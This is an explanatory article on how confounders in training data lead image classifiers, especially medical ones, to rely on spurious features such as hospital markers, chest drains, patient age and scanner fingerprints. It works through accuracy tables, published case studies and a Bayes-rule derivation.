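# Confounding in Training Data and Spurious Features in Image Classifiers

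## What confounding means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, or one of a thousand kinds of object for an ordinary photograph. Developers build it by collecting many pictures, labelling each with the correct class, and letting an algorithm adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. A problem arises when something else in the pictures is also correlated with the label. If most of the patients with a disease are old and most of the healthy people are young, a program that recognises old age will match the labels almost as well as one that recognises the disease. Age is then a confounder, and the program may come to depend on it without anyone noticing.

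Most image classifiers today are neural networks. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) describes the usual design. A feature extractor turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called learned features, that respond to patterns in the image. A predictor then combines these numbers into an answer, and training adjusts both parts together. In older systems, engineers wrote the features by hand, so they had to state, at least in code, what they thought mattered in the picture. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that automatic feature extraction removed this step. The training examples now determine what counts as relevant.

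For n training pictures x<sub>i</sub> with labels y<sub>i</sub>, the algorithm looks for the function f that makes this average as small as possible:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

The loss L measures how far the output f(x<sub>i</sub>) lies from the label. This is ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula has no term for how the network arrived at its answer.

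Developers test the trained classifier on a held-out test set of pictures not used in training, usually chosen at random. They do this because a flexible model can fit its training examples so tightly that it fails on new ones, and its score on the training examples won't reveal the problem (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*). A random test set reveals this problem but not a confounder, because the confounder is linked to the label in the test pictures just as it is in the training pictures. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that high scores therefore persist through model selection and evaluation. Performance can then drop sharply in a new setting where the link has changed.

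### The confounder in epidemiology and in prediction

Epidemiologists use the term "confounder" when studying whether an exposure causes an outcome. Later-born children have Down syndrome more often than first-born children, but birth order does not cause the condition. The confounder is maternal age. Mothers are older when they have their later children, and a mother's age raises the risk regardless of birth order. Among children whose mothers were the same age when they gave birth, the apparent effect of birth order disappears.

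Traditionally, a confounder is a variable that precedes the exposure, is associated with it, and is also associated with the outcome among people with the same exposure. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, trace this definition to the 1970s. They consider it inadequate because adjusting for some variables that meet it introduces bias where there was none. After comparing six candidate definitions, they settle on a stricter one, in which a confounder belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set of prior variables. A set is sufficient if adjusting for all its variables isolates the causal effect, and minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient.

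Both definitions assume that someone is trying to estimate a causal effect, which a classifier does not do. A classifier that predicts pneumonia from an X-ray, for example, is not used to find out whether the X-ray causes pneumonia. Dockès and colleagues conclude that the concept of confounding does not carry over to classifiers, and they quote a standard textbook on causal inference, according to which "no adjustment for confounding is necessary" for pure prediction. They give the example of fever, where a temperature reading is useful to a doctor whether the high temperature is a cause or a consequence of illness.

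A predictor can rely on the wrong cue, and *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes three possible consequences. Researchers may believe they have found a link between brain structure and intelligence when the predictor has only detected age. The predictor may be useless in practice, since a date of birth would give the same information without an expensive MRI scan. Its accuracy may also fall on later data in which the confounder behaves differently. The paper's plainest example is head motion, which varies with age and leaves traces in the scan, so a supposed measure of brain ageing may measure little more than how much people moved.

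Confounding can be described with three variables: the image X, the label y and the confounder c. For example, y could be a brain disease and c the patient's age. The disease alters the scan, and the developer wants the classifier to use this link between X and y. Age also alters the scan, for instance around the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, and in the training data it is correlated with the diagnosis. The classifier can therefore predict the label in two ways, either from the marks of disease or by inferring the patient's age from the scan and the likely diagnosis from the age. The second way works only if c is linked to both X and y. The network cannot detect an attribute that leaves no trace in the image, and using one that is unrelated to the label in training does not reduce the loss.

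*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) treats a variable as a confound only if it affects the image and its link with the target differs between the sample and the population where the model will be used. If women score higher on a clinical scale in both the sample and that population, sex is not a confound for a model that predicts the score. This definition is precise, but applying it requires knowing the population of use in advance, and developers often don't. Under a broader definition, which is easier to apply, a confounder is an attribute that is linked in the training data to both the label and how the image looks, but is not what the classifier is meant to detect. This definition leaves open whether the link will hold elsewhere, which is often the most important question.

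### How 95% accuracy can hide a failure

Imagine a classifier for that brain disease, and a held-out test set of 1,000 scans, half of them from patients and half from healthy people. The classifier gets 950 right. Here are the same invented results by diagnosis and age:

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 470 scans, 467 right (99%) | 30 scans, 1 right (3%) |
| Healthy | 20 scans, 5 right (25%) | 480 scans, 477 right (99%) |

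Each cell is a group, which contains all the cases that share one combination of label and confounder. The older patients and the younger healthy people are aligned cases, which follow the link between age and disease in the training set. The other 50 people are conflicting cases, which go against that link. Both terms come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), where a case is aligned if a rule that uses only the confounder would classify it correctly.

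Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, here 3%. The classifier will almost certainly miss the disease in a younger patient. Splitting the score by diagnosis, as medical papers usually do, doesn't reveal this failure either, because the classifier finds 94% of the diseased and clears 96% of the healthy. A rule that called every older person diseased and every younger person healthy would also have scored exactly 950, so average accuracy on this test set can't distinguish the classifier from an age detector.

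A balanced test set, in which the confounder no longer predicts the label, could reveal this reliance on the confounder. Nam and colleagues build theirs with equal numbers in every group, while Chyzhyk and colleagues select a subset of the data in which confounder and target are independent. With four groups of equal size, the classifier in the table would score about 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

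Real datasets can be just as lopsided. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, list the group sizes for a dozen of them. In Waterbirds, a popular test dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In a collection of chest X-rays from more than one site, the smallest group has 574 of about 338,000. Small groups also make worst-group accuracy hard to estimate. One correct answer in 30 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere up to about 17%, and Delzer and Bender found that with so few examples, worst-group accuracy was an unreliable way to choose between models.

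A spurious feature is something in the image that the classifier uses because it was correlated with the label in training, even though it is not a sign of the class itself. In the example, the spurious features are the visible traces of age. A shortcut is a decision rule built on these features, for example "looks old, therefore diseased". It works on data like the training set but fails when the correlation between the features and the label changes.

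### What a network encodes and what it relies on

A network encodes an attribute, such as age, if someone can read the attribute from its internal features, and it relies on the attribute if its predictions depend on it. Showing that a network encodes age is easy, but it does not establish that the network relies on age.

Zhao and colleagues tested both whether a network encoded a confounder and whether it relied on it. They trained the network to distinguish brain scans of 122 people with HIV from those of 223 healthy controls. The patients were older, averaging 51 years against 45. To check encoding, they trained a second, small network to predict age from the learned features. Among the controls, its predictions correlated with true age at 0.95. To check reliance, they measured accuracy on a subset in which patients and controls had the same ages, so that age could no longer help. Accuracy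 averaged over patients and controls fell modestly, from 71.6% on everyone to 68.4% on the subset, but within the subset the network identified 65.7% of the older patients and only 36.3% of the younger ones. HIV may be harder to detect in younger brains, but that can't fully explain the gap, since a version of the network trained to discard age identified 62.7% of the same younger patients.

A more direct way to test whether a classifier relies on an attribute is to change the attribute and see whether the prediction changes. A counterfactual image is a generated version of an image, changed just enough to alter the classifier's prediction or one chosen attribute. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes such a test for classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained classifiers on datasets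 with ten levels of correlation between effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken. They then generated a version of each test image with a different view. The stronger the correlation in training, the more often changing the view changed the diagnosis. Ordinary random alterations of the same images produced no such rise, so the effect came from the view and not from a general sensitivity to edited images.

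### When a correlated feature becomes harmful

Since a network may not use a correlation in its data, some researchers judge a feature by how the classifier uses it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three stages and illustrates them with the hummingbird class in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the hummingbird pictures also show a bird feeder. The feeder is a correlated feature because it often appears with the bird, although a feeder in the picture doesn't mean that a hummingbird is there. It becomes spurious once the classifier learns it as a feature of the class, and harmful if a feeder without a hummingbird is enough to make the classifier predict "hummingbird".

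The middle stage is little cause for concern. People also use context to become surer of what they see, and a classifier that is slightly more confident about a hummingbird near a feeder is not making a mistake. Nam and colleagues had already shown that classifiers do not automatically use a correlation in their training data. The same link between a digit's colour and shape misled their networks badly when the task was to name the digit, but hardly at all when the task was to name the colour.

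Neuhaus and colleagues examined all 1,000 classes and found 322 spurious features in 233 of them. For some features, they collected real photographs that showed the feature without the object, and four different networks all gave the same wrong answer. The networks classified graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". They classified a bee on a feeder as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is itself one of the classes. The standard test set can't reveal the simplest of these errors, because it contains few pictures of an empty feeder and none labeled as such. Another kind of error does lower accuracy. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifiers labeled many fountains as fireboats.

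They compared classifiers by AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The positives were pictures of a class, and the negatives were pictures with only the spurious feature. The network they had used to search for the features averaged 0.63 over 100 classes. Stronger networks trained on the same 1,000 classes reached 0.80 to 0.88, and networks first trained on a larger collection, in which some of the spurious objects are themselves classes, reached 0.89 to 0.92. Foundation models, which are large pretrained networks whose features developers reuse for many tasks, often without further training, scored no higher after adaptation to ImageNet. These numbers rank classifiers but don't measure how often they fail, because the team kept only photographs that had already fooled at least two of four chosen networks,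 including the lowest-scoring one.

### One problem, several names

According to Delzer and Bender, separate research communities pursue the same goal under different names and mostly cite their own members. They list shortcut learning, simplicity bias, invariant risk minimisation, distributionally robust optimisation and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add dataset bias and group robustness.

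*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that many machine-learning papers call the misleading feature the confounder. In a causal analysis of the bird pictures, the confounder would be the bird's characteristics, which determine both where it lives and what it is. The water in the background would only be correlated with the label. The survey recommends using "confounder" only in the causal sense, but much of the medical imaging literature does not follow this advice.

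Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang read 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Another 126 treated a correlation as spurious because it fails to generalise to new data, and 104 because it is irrelevant to the task. Others objected that it does social harm or that a human would not use it. The most common criterion, failure to generalise, is less firm than it sounds, because every correlation fails on some data and, as Bell and Wang observe, researchers who use the criterion rarely say which new data they mean.

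### Small groups, wrong labels and chance

Three other faults in a dataset can produce similar symptoms, and they call for different remedies.

A group may be rare without being linked to the label. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training scans come from older people and 100 from younger people, and that half of each group has the disease. A classifier may do badly on younger people because the training data has so few of them, but it cannot use age as a shortcut because age does not predict the diagnosis. More scans of younger people, in the same proportions, would help. They would not help much in a dataset like the one in the table, because nearly all of the added younger people would be healthy and age would still predict disease as strongly. Yang and colleagues treat rare groups and spurious correlations as separate kinds of shift, along with rare classes and attributes missing from training.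 They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods and found that existing methods helped against some kinds and not others.

Mislabeling is a separate problem from confounding, which can lead a classifier astray even when every label is correct. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes datasets in which annotators mislabel some subgroups more often than others. The two problems can occur together. If doctors tend to miss a disease in young people, the labels will associate youth with health, and even a balanced test set will give misleading results, because its labels contain the same mistakes.

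The correlation may also be due to chance. Ye and colleagues count random variation in the sample among the sources of spurious correlation, and Bell and Wang give the example of a link between the phase of the moon and air pollution that a new sample corrects. Chance correlations shrink with more data. Between two unrelated attributes, the correlation is typically about one divided by the square root of the number of cases, so roughly 0.1 in 100 images and 0.01 in 10,000. In the table, age and disease correlate at 0.90 over 1,000 cases, where chance would account for about 0.03. Confounding does not shrink in this way because, as Dockès and colleagues stress, collecting more data from the same sources does not reduce a systematic bias.

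### Links from nature and links from data gathering

Some of the links that mislead a classifier exist in the world, and others arise when someone assembles the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls them world-induced and sampling-induced. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a representative sample of photographs would link the bird to the background. But if a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, the link between signature and bird results from where the pictures came from.

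In medicine, age is the standard example of a natural link, since many diseases become more common as people grow older. Dombrowski and colleagues note that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and that a model may diagnose less well without such information. Links that come from how the data were gathered include the hospital where a scan was taken and the six-year age gap in the HIV study, which depended on whom the researchers scanned. Not all misleading links come from a common cause. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also mentions selection bias and reverse causation. A chest drain is an example of reverse causation, since doctors insert it because of the diagnosis.

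A natural link can be spurious in the statistician's sense and still be dependable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night sky. Neither affects the other, but both follow the moon, so a model might predict the tide from the brightness fairly well for as long as the moon remains. The link between age and disease is less dependable. It holds in most places, but its strength depends on the patient population, so the link a classifier learns from patients in a geriatric ward will be wrong for a student clinic.

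The two kinds of link can also combine. For example, a team that recruits dementia patients from a memory clinic and healthy controls from a university exaggerates a real association. Rao and colleagues' definition handles this case well because it depends only on whether the link in the sample matches the link in the population where the classifier will be used.

A link created by how the data were collected should be the easier kind to expose, because data that other people collected elsewhere often lack it. But Dockès and colleagues warn that separate teams can make the same selection without knowing it. If severely ill patients are hard to recruit, they will be missing from everyone's dataset, and a classifier can pass a test at an outside hospital while still relying on its shortcut.

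## How training data come to link a label with something irrelevant

### Common causes

The simplest case is the brain-disease example, where age affects both the diagnosis and the scan. Age plays the same role in datasets on glaucoma, an eye disease, where patients are often older than the healthy people. In a non-medical example, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, a person's sex is correlated with both face shape and the likelihood of blond hair.

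A common cause usually affects the whole image, so a developer can't crop out its effects. Because the link is natural, it may also hold at other hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, give a hypothetical example in which COVID-19 is more common in one sex. They found that networks trained to recognise sex from chest X-rays still did well on X-rays from other hospitals. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use sex at those hospitals too, and doing so would improve its score in a test there.

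### Cases and controls from different places

Selection can create a link that does not exist in the population. When a disease is rare or new, developers often take images of patients from one collection and images of healthy people from another, so anything that differs between the collections predicts the label. The six-year age gap in the HIV brain scans was a mild case. The first COVID-19 datasets were an extreme case because an image's source predicted its label almost perfectly.

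DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind. They took the negatives from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken before the disease appeared. They took the positives from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. They also built a second dataset that looked safer because both classes came from one region of Spain. Networks trained on each dataset reached an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other, losing about half of their advantage over guessing.

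The Spanish data failed because the positives and negatives still came from separate collections. One collection came from a single hospital and the other from several, and they dated from different years. The X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of the positives but only 5% of the negatives.

Other traces were easier to see, such as the small marker that radiographers place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right. Its style differed between the collections. When the team pasted a marker from a positive image into a negative one, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Almost none of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. The position of the shoulders mattered too, and it differed in the same direction in both datasets, so even the scores of 0.70 to 0.76 may partly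 reflect shortcuts.

Removing the markers would not have been enough, because contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also be linked to the label. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) altered one of these properties in half of a set of normal chest X-rays and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since none of the patients had a disease, the network could learn only the altered property. They then applied it to COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, where sharpness alone separated positives from negatives with an AUC of 0.84 and contrast alone with 0.81. On three collections that medical institutions had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

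A classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test set and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three outside collections. Zhang and colleagues trained another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where both classes came from the same hospitals over the same eight months. It scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside collections. One of those collections came from the same Spanish region that DeGrave and colleagues had used, but its negatives dated from the same months as its positives. This suggests that the earlier problem came from how positives and negatives were paired rather than from the images themselves.

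DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The same caution applies to developers who enlarge a small class with generated images, since Zhang and colleagues found that contrast alone separated realistic synthetic X-rays from real ones almost perfectly.

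### Pooling hospitals with different disease rates

A hospital becomes a confounder if the disease is more common there than at another hospital, even when every hospital supplies both sick and healthy patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labeled pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a network on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together and kept the Indiana images as an external test set.

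The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 on Indiana's. Much of the higher score could be achieved without medical knowledge, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image reached 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this rule is useless, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as networks trained on each hospital alone.

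Pooling clearly inflated the internal score, but the drop at Indiana does not show that pooling made the network worse. The pooled network scored 0.815 there, higher than the two single-hospital networks, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues then drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

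| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the network appeared to perform on internal data. When the rates were equal, its internal and external scores were nearly the same. The Indiana figures are uncertain by about 0.09 either way because only 39 of that system's X-rays were positive for pneumonia.

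A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The corner markers helped, but they weren't necessary. When NIH images were divided into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The same problem can occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could classify portable X-rays without error as coming from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

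### Traces of treatment

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so the drain appears in the X-ray because of the diagnosis. The drain is easy to see, while the air can be much harder to spot.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had a radiologist review the mistakes of a network trained on ChestX-ray14. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A missed diagnosis does the most harm in the cases without a drain,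 which are untreated, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from radiologists' reports, and that some images taken after treatment still carry a positive label. Training on these labels therefore partly rewards a network for detecting drains.

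The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove reliance on drains, because the treated cases might be easier to detect for other reasons. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers firmer evidence. Earlier work had found that networks detect pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other, and drains are unevenly distributed between men and women. When the study balanced the test subjects and training data by drain, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant, so drains accounted for much of it.

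In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images and text, and found an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This small gap is compatible with heavy reliance on drains. Each subset contained both diseased and disease-free patients, and if everyone in a subset has a drain, the drain cannot help to rank one patient above another. The drain labels for the disease-free patients came from another network, and they were wrong in three of the five images that the team inspected.

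Doctors everywhere use chest drains, so a classifier that detects them may do well at many outside hospitals. Zech and colleagues point out that it could still fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has treated them. Whether a trace of treatment is spurious also depends on the label. In a collection of bone X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network detected images with surgical hardware especially well, scoring 0.98 on them against 0.91 overall. Metal in a bone is abnormal, so hardware is a valid feature for predicting that label.

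### Devices and dates

Machines also leave traces in their images, and these can differ even between machines of the same model. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four units of one photoacoustic scanner, which sends laser pulses into the body and forms an image from the sound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The units differed in laser energy, sensor noise and probe membrane. Some had broken or mistimed sensors, which caused streaks across the image.

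Two of the units had scanned the calves of 295 people, of whom 153 had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The researchers corrected the images for the known faults, which reduced the visible differences, but a network could still identify the unit with an AUC of 1.0. Its AUC was 0.98 on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the picture, using all the laser wavelengths.

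These fingerprints did little harm as long as they did not predict the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues chose training sets in which the correlation between unit and disease ranged from −1 to 1. When it was zero, the disease classifier performed about equally well on both units. When it was −0.5, the classifier did well on test sets with an equal or stronger negative correlation, but its AUC fell steadily as the correlation in the test set weakened or turned positive. Bias was visible even at −0.25 and 0.25, which a small study could reach by accident, and at −1 and 1 the classifier's output depended entirely on the unit.

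The two units were different versions of the model, one with European certification and one without, so units of the same version may differ less. The experiment still shows that a shared model name does not make pooling safe.

A single device can cause the same problem because it changes over time as sensors wear out and engineers replace parts and update software. If a team scans all its patients in spring and all its controls in autumn, the state of the machine will predict the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues warn about such sequential enrolment, although they did not test it. Teams have to address the problem early, because scanning patients and controls in mixed order takes little extra effort, whereas removing the machine's traces from the images afterwards may not work at all.

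### Labels that depend on the group

Labelling mistakes that are more common in one group can link the label to the group, even if the disease is equally common in every group. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that labels X-rays from radiologists' reports and is more accurate on reports in English than in Spanish. Its labels can therefore depend on location. Scanners at each location leave their own marks on the images, and a classifier can use these marks to predict the program's labels.

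In the pneumonia study, Mount Sinai's software counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Part of the 34.2% may therefore reflect labelling rather than illness.

How much harm such labels do depends on how clearly the image reveals the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this with the law of total probability. For an image x, a label y and a group attribute c:

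$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The first factor is the labelling pattern within a group, and the second is the probability that the image comes from that group. If the image contains no information about the group, the second factor is just the group's share of the dataset. The network must then apply one averaged rule to all images, so the correct labels in one group dilute the errors in the other. If the network can identify the group from the image, it can learn a separate rule for each group, including one based on the mislabelled group's wrong labels.

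They tested this on 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and an attribute such as age, sex or race. In each, they changed 25% of the positive labels in one group to negative, trained networks on the result and tested them on correct labels. The networks' ability to recognise the group ranged from an AUC of 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where the AUC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy on the mislabelled group fell, and the loss tended to grow as the group became easier to recognise.

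The result agrees with the theory, but the experiment also has a confounder. All six combinations above 0.9 used chest X-rays, and all five below 0.9 used images of eyes or skin. Some of the difference might come from the type of image or the size of the dataset.

### Differences in prevalence, presentation and annotation

Jones and colleagues sort dataset bias by where the attribute enters the chain that runs from disease to image and label. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, had already argued for using causal reasoning to guide how researchers collect and annotate such data. The later scheme separates the marks that a disease leaves in the image, x<sub>d</sub>, from the marks of the attribute, x<sub>c</sub>. A dataset is unbiased if the second kind adds nothing once the first is known:

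$$P(y \mid x_d, x_c) = P(y \mid x_d)$$

This equality fails if the attribute is linked to how common the disease is, how it looks, or how people label it. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) illustrates each case with sex and chest X-rays, as shown in the middle column here.

| Difference | Example | Routes that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | More of the men in the dataset have the disease | Common causes, separate sources for cases and controls, pooling |
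| Presentation | Doctors diagnose one sex later, so the disease looks more advanced | Devices or dates that change how the disease looks, selection of severe cases |
| Annotation | Labelling standards differ between the sexes | Biased labelling |

The device and the chest drain fit the rows less neatly. A device can belong in either of the first two. In the photoacoustic experiment, the link came from prevalence, because the share of patients differed between the units, but a scanner that blurs small lesions would also change how the disease looks. The chest drain resembles a difference in prevalence, since pneumothorax is more common among people with drains. However, the disease leads to the drain, and treatment may also change the appearance of the lung.

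The scheme matters because each of the three differences needs its own remedy. According to Jones and colleagues, resampling the data can in principle correct an unwanted difference in prevalence. An unwanted difference in presentation may have no general solution except better data. Inconsistent labels may require relabeling the images.

Only some differences in prevalence between groups need a remedy, and identifying them requires knowing how the patients came to be in the dataset, not just the data itself. Jones and colleagues compare the link between age and Alzheimer's disease with a link between race and skin cancer that arises because some groups have less access to dermatologists. Both can produce the same pattern in a dataset, but a classifier should probably use only the first, because it will still hold where doctors use the classifier.

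Real datasets can also contain all three differences at once, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge their simple diagrams do not cover. Mount Sinai's X-rays came largely from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so pneumonia was probably more common among them and may have looked more severe. The software also applied the pneumonia label more readily to their X-rays. Resampling the hospitals to equal pneumonia rates would correct the difference in prevalence but not the other two.

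## Why the most accurate predictor on confounded data uses the confounder

If a confounder adds information about the label beyond what the rest of the image provides, the predictor with the lowest possible error on the confounded data uses it. Ordinary training aims to find that predictor, so a classifier can rely on a confounder even when its design and training have no flaws. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) explains that minimising the average error favours any informative feature, including one whose link with the label may later change.

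### How the evidence adds up

Suppose that y = 1 means a patient has the disease and y = 0 means they don't. The scan may show a sign of the disease, s, and the patient has a confounding attribute, c, such as being older. Suppose also that s and c are independent given the label. Among people with the disease, the sign is then equally common in older and younger patients, and the same holds among healthy people. Bayes' rule gives the probability of disease:

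$$P(y=1 \mid s,c) = \frac{P(s \mid y=1)\,P(c \mid y=1)\,P(y=1)}{P(s,c)}$$

The probability of being healthy has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves the odds of disease. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid s,c)}{P(y=0 \mid s,c)} = \log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} + \log\frac{P(s \mid y=1)}{P(s \mid y=0)} + \log\frac{P(c \mid y=1)}{P(c \mid y=0)}$$

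The left side is the log-odds of disease, which is zero at a probability of 50% and rises as disease becomes more likely. The first term on the right depends on how common the disease is in the dataset. The second compares how often diseased and healthy people show this sign, and the third makes the same comparison for the confounder. The formula treats medical evidence and a side effect of data collection the same way.

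*Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the third term for a model that sees only a spurious cue. If the cue agrees with the label at rate λ, the output with the lowest loss has size log(λ/(1−λ)).

The conclusion does not require independence, which only simplifies the arithmetic. Without independence, the third term compares diseased and healthy people who have the same sign. It is zero only if the confounder adds no information about the disease once the sign is known.

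### A predictor that ignores the disease sign

Suppose half the people in a dataset have the disease. The sign is right in 80% of cases, so it appears in 80% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy, a ratio of 4. Age agrees with the label in 90% of cases, a ratio of 9. With equal classes, the prior odds are 1, and the best predictor multiplies or divides by these two ratios:

| | Older | Younger |
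|---|---|---|
| Sign present | odds 36, probability 0.97 | odds 0.44, probability 0.31 |
| Sign absent | odds 2.25, probability 0.69 | odds 0.03, probability 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.5, this predictor classifies every older person as diseased and every younger person as healthy. The sign changes the scores but never the classification. Accuracy is 90% on the training distribution, 100% on aligned cases and 0% on conflicting cases. On a balanced test set, accuracy is 50%, while a predictor using only the sign would reach 80%.

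Experiments with artificial data come close to these predictions. In one experiment, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* used a stable cue that was right 75% of the time and an unstable cue that was right 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A small network with ordinary training scored 9.9% on the test set, almost exactly what it would score by following the unstable cue.

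*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a similar test with images, called Colored MNIST. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given the same digits in grey scored about 73% on both.

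The third term can also be large in real data. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the odds of a positive label were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH. If the appearance of the lungs in an X-ray implies a 10% probability of a positive label at the NIH, the same appearance implies about 83% at Mount Sinai. A network trained to match the labels should account for this difference, even if part of it comes from looser labelling.

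### A weaker link still shifts the scores

If age agrees with the label in only 75% of cases, its ratio falls to 3 and the sign outweighs it. At a threshold of 0.5, the predictor follows the sign and is right 80% of the time in every group, so worst-group accuracy would show no problem.

The scores still depend on age. A patient with the sign scores 0.92 if older and 0.57 if younger. A clinic with few specialists might raise the threshold to 0.7 so that only the most likely cases reach them. The classifier would then flag 80% of the older patients with the disease and none of the younger ones. If the clinic instead lowered the threshold to 0.4 to miss fewer cases, the classifier would flag every older person, sick or healthy.

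Training favours these scores even though they don't improve accuracy, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalises a low probability for the correct class even when the classifier's decision is right. In this example, adding age to the sign lowers the average loss from 0.50 to 0.42 while accuracy stays at 80%.

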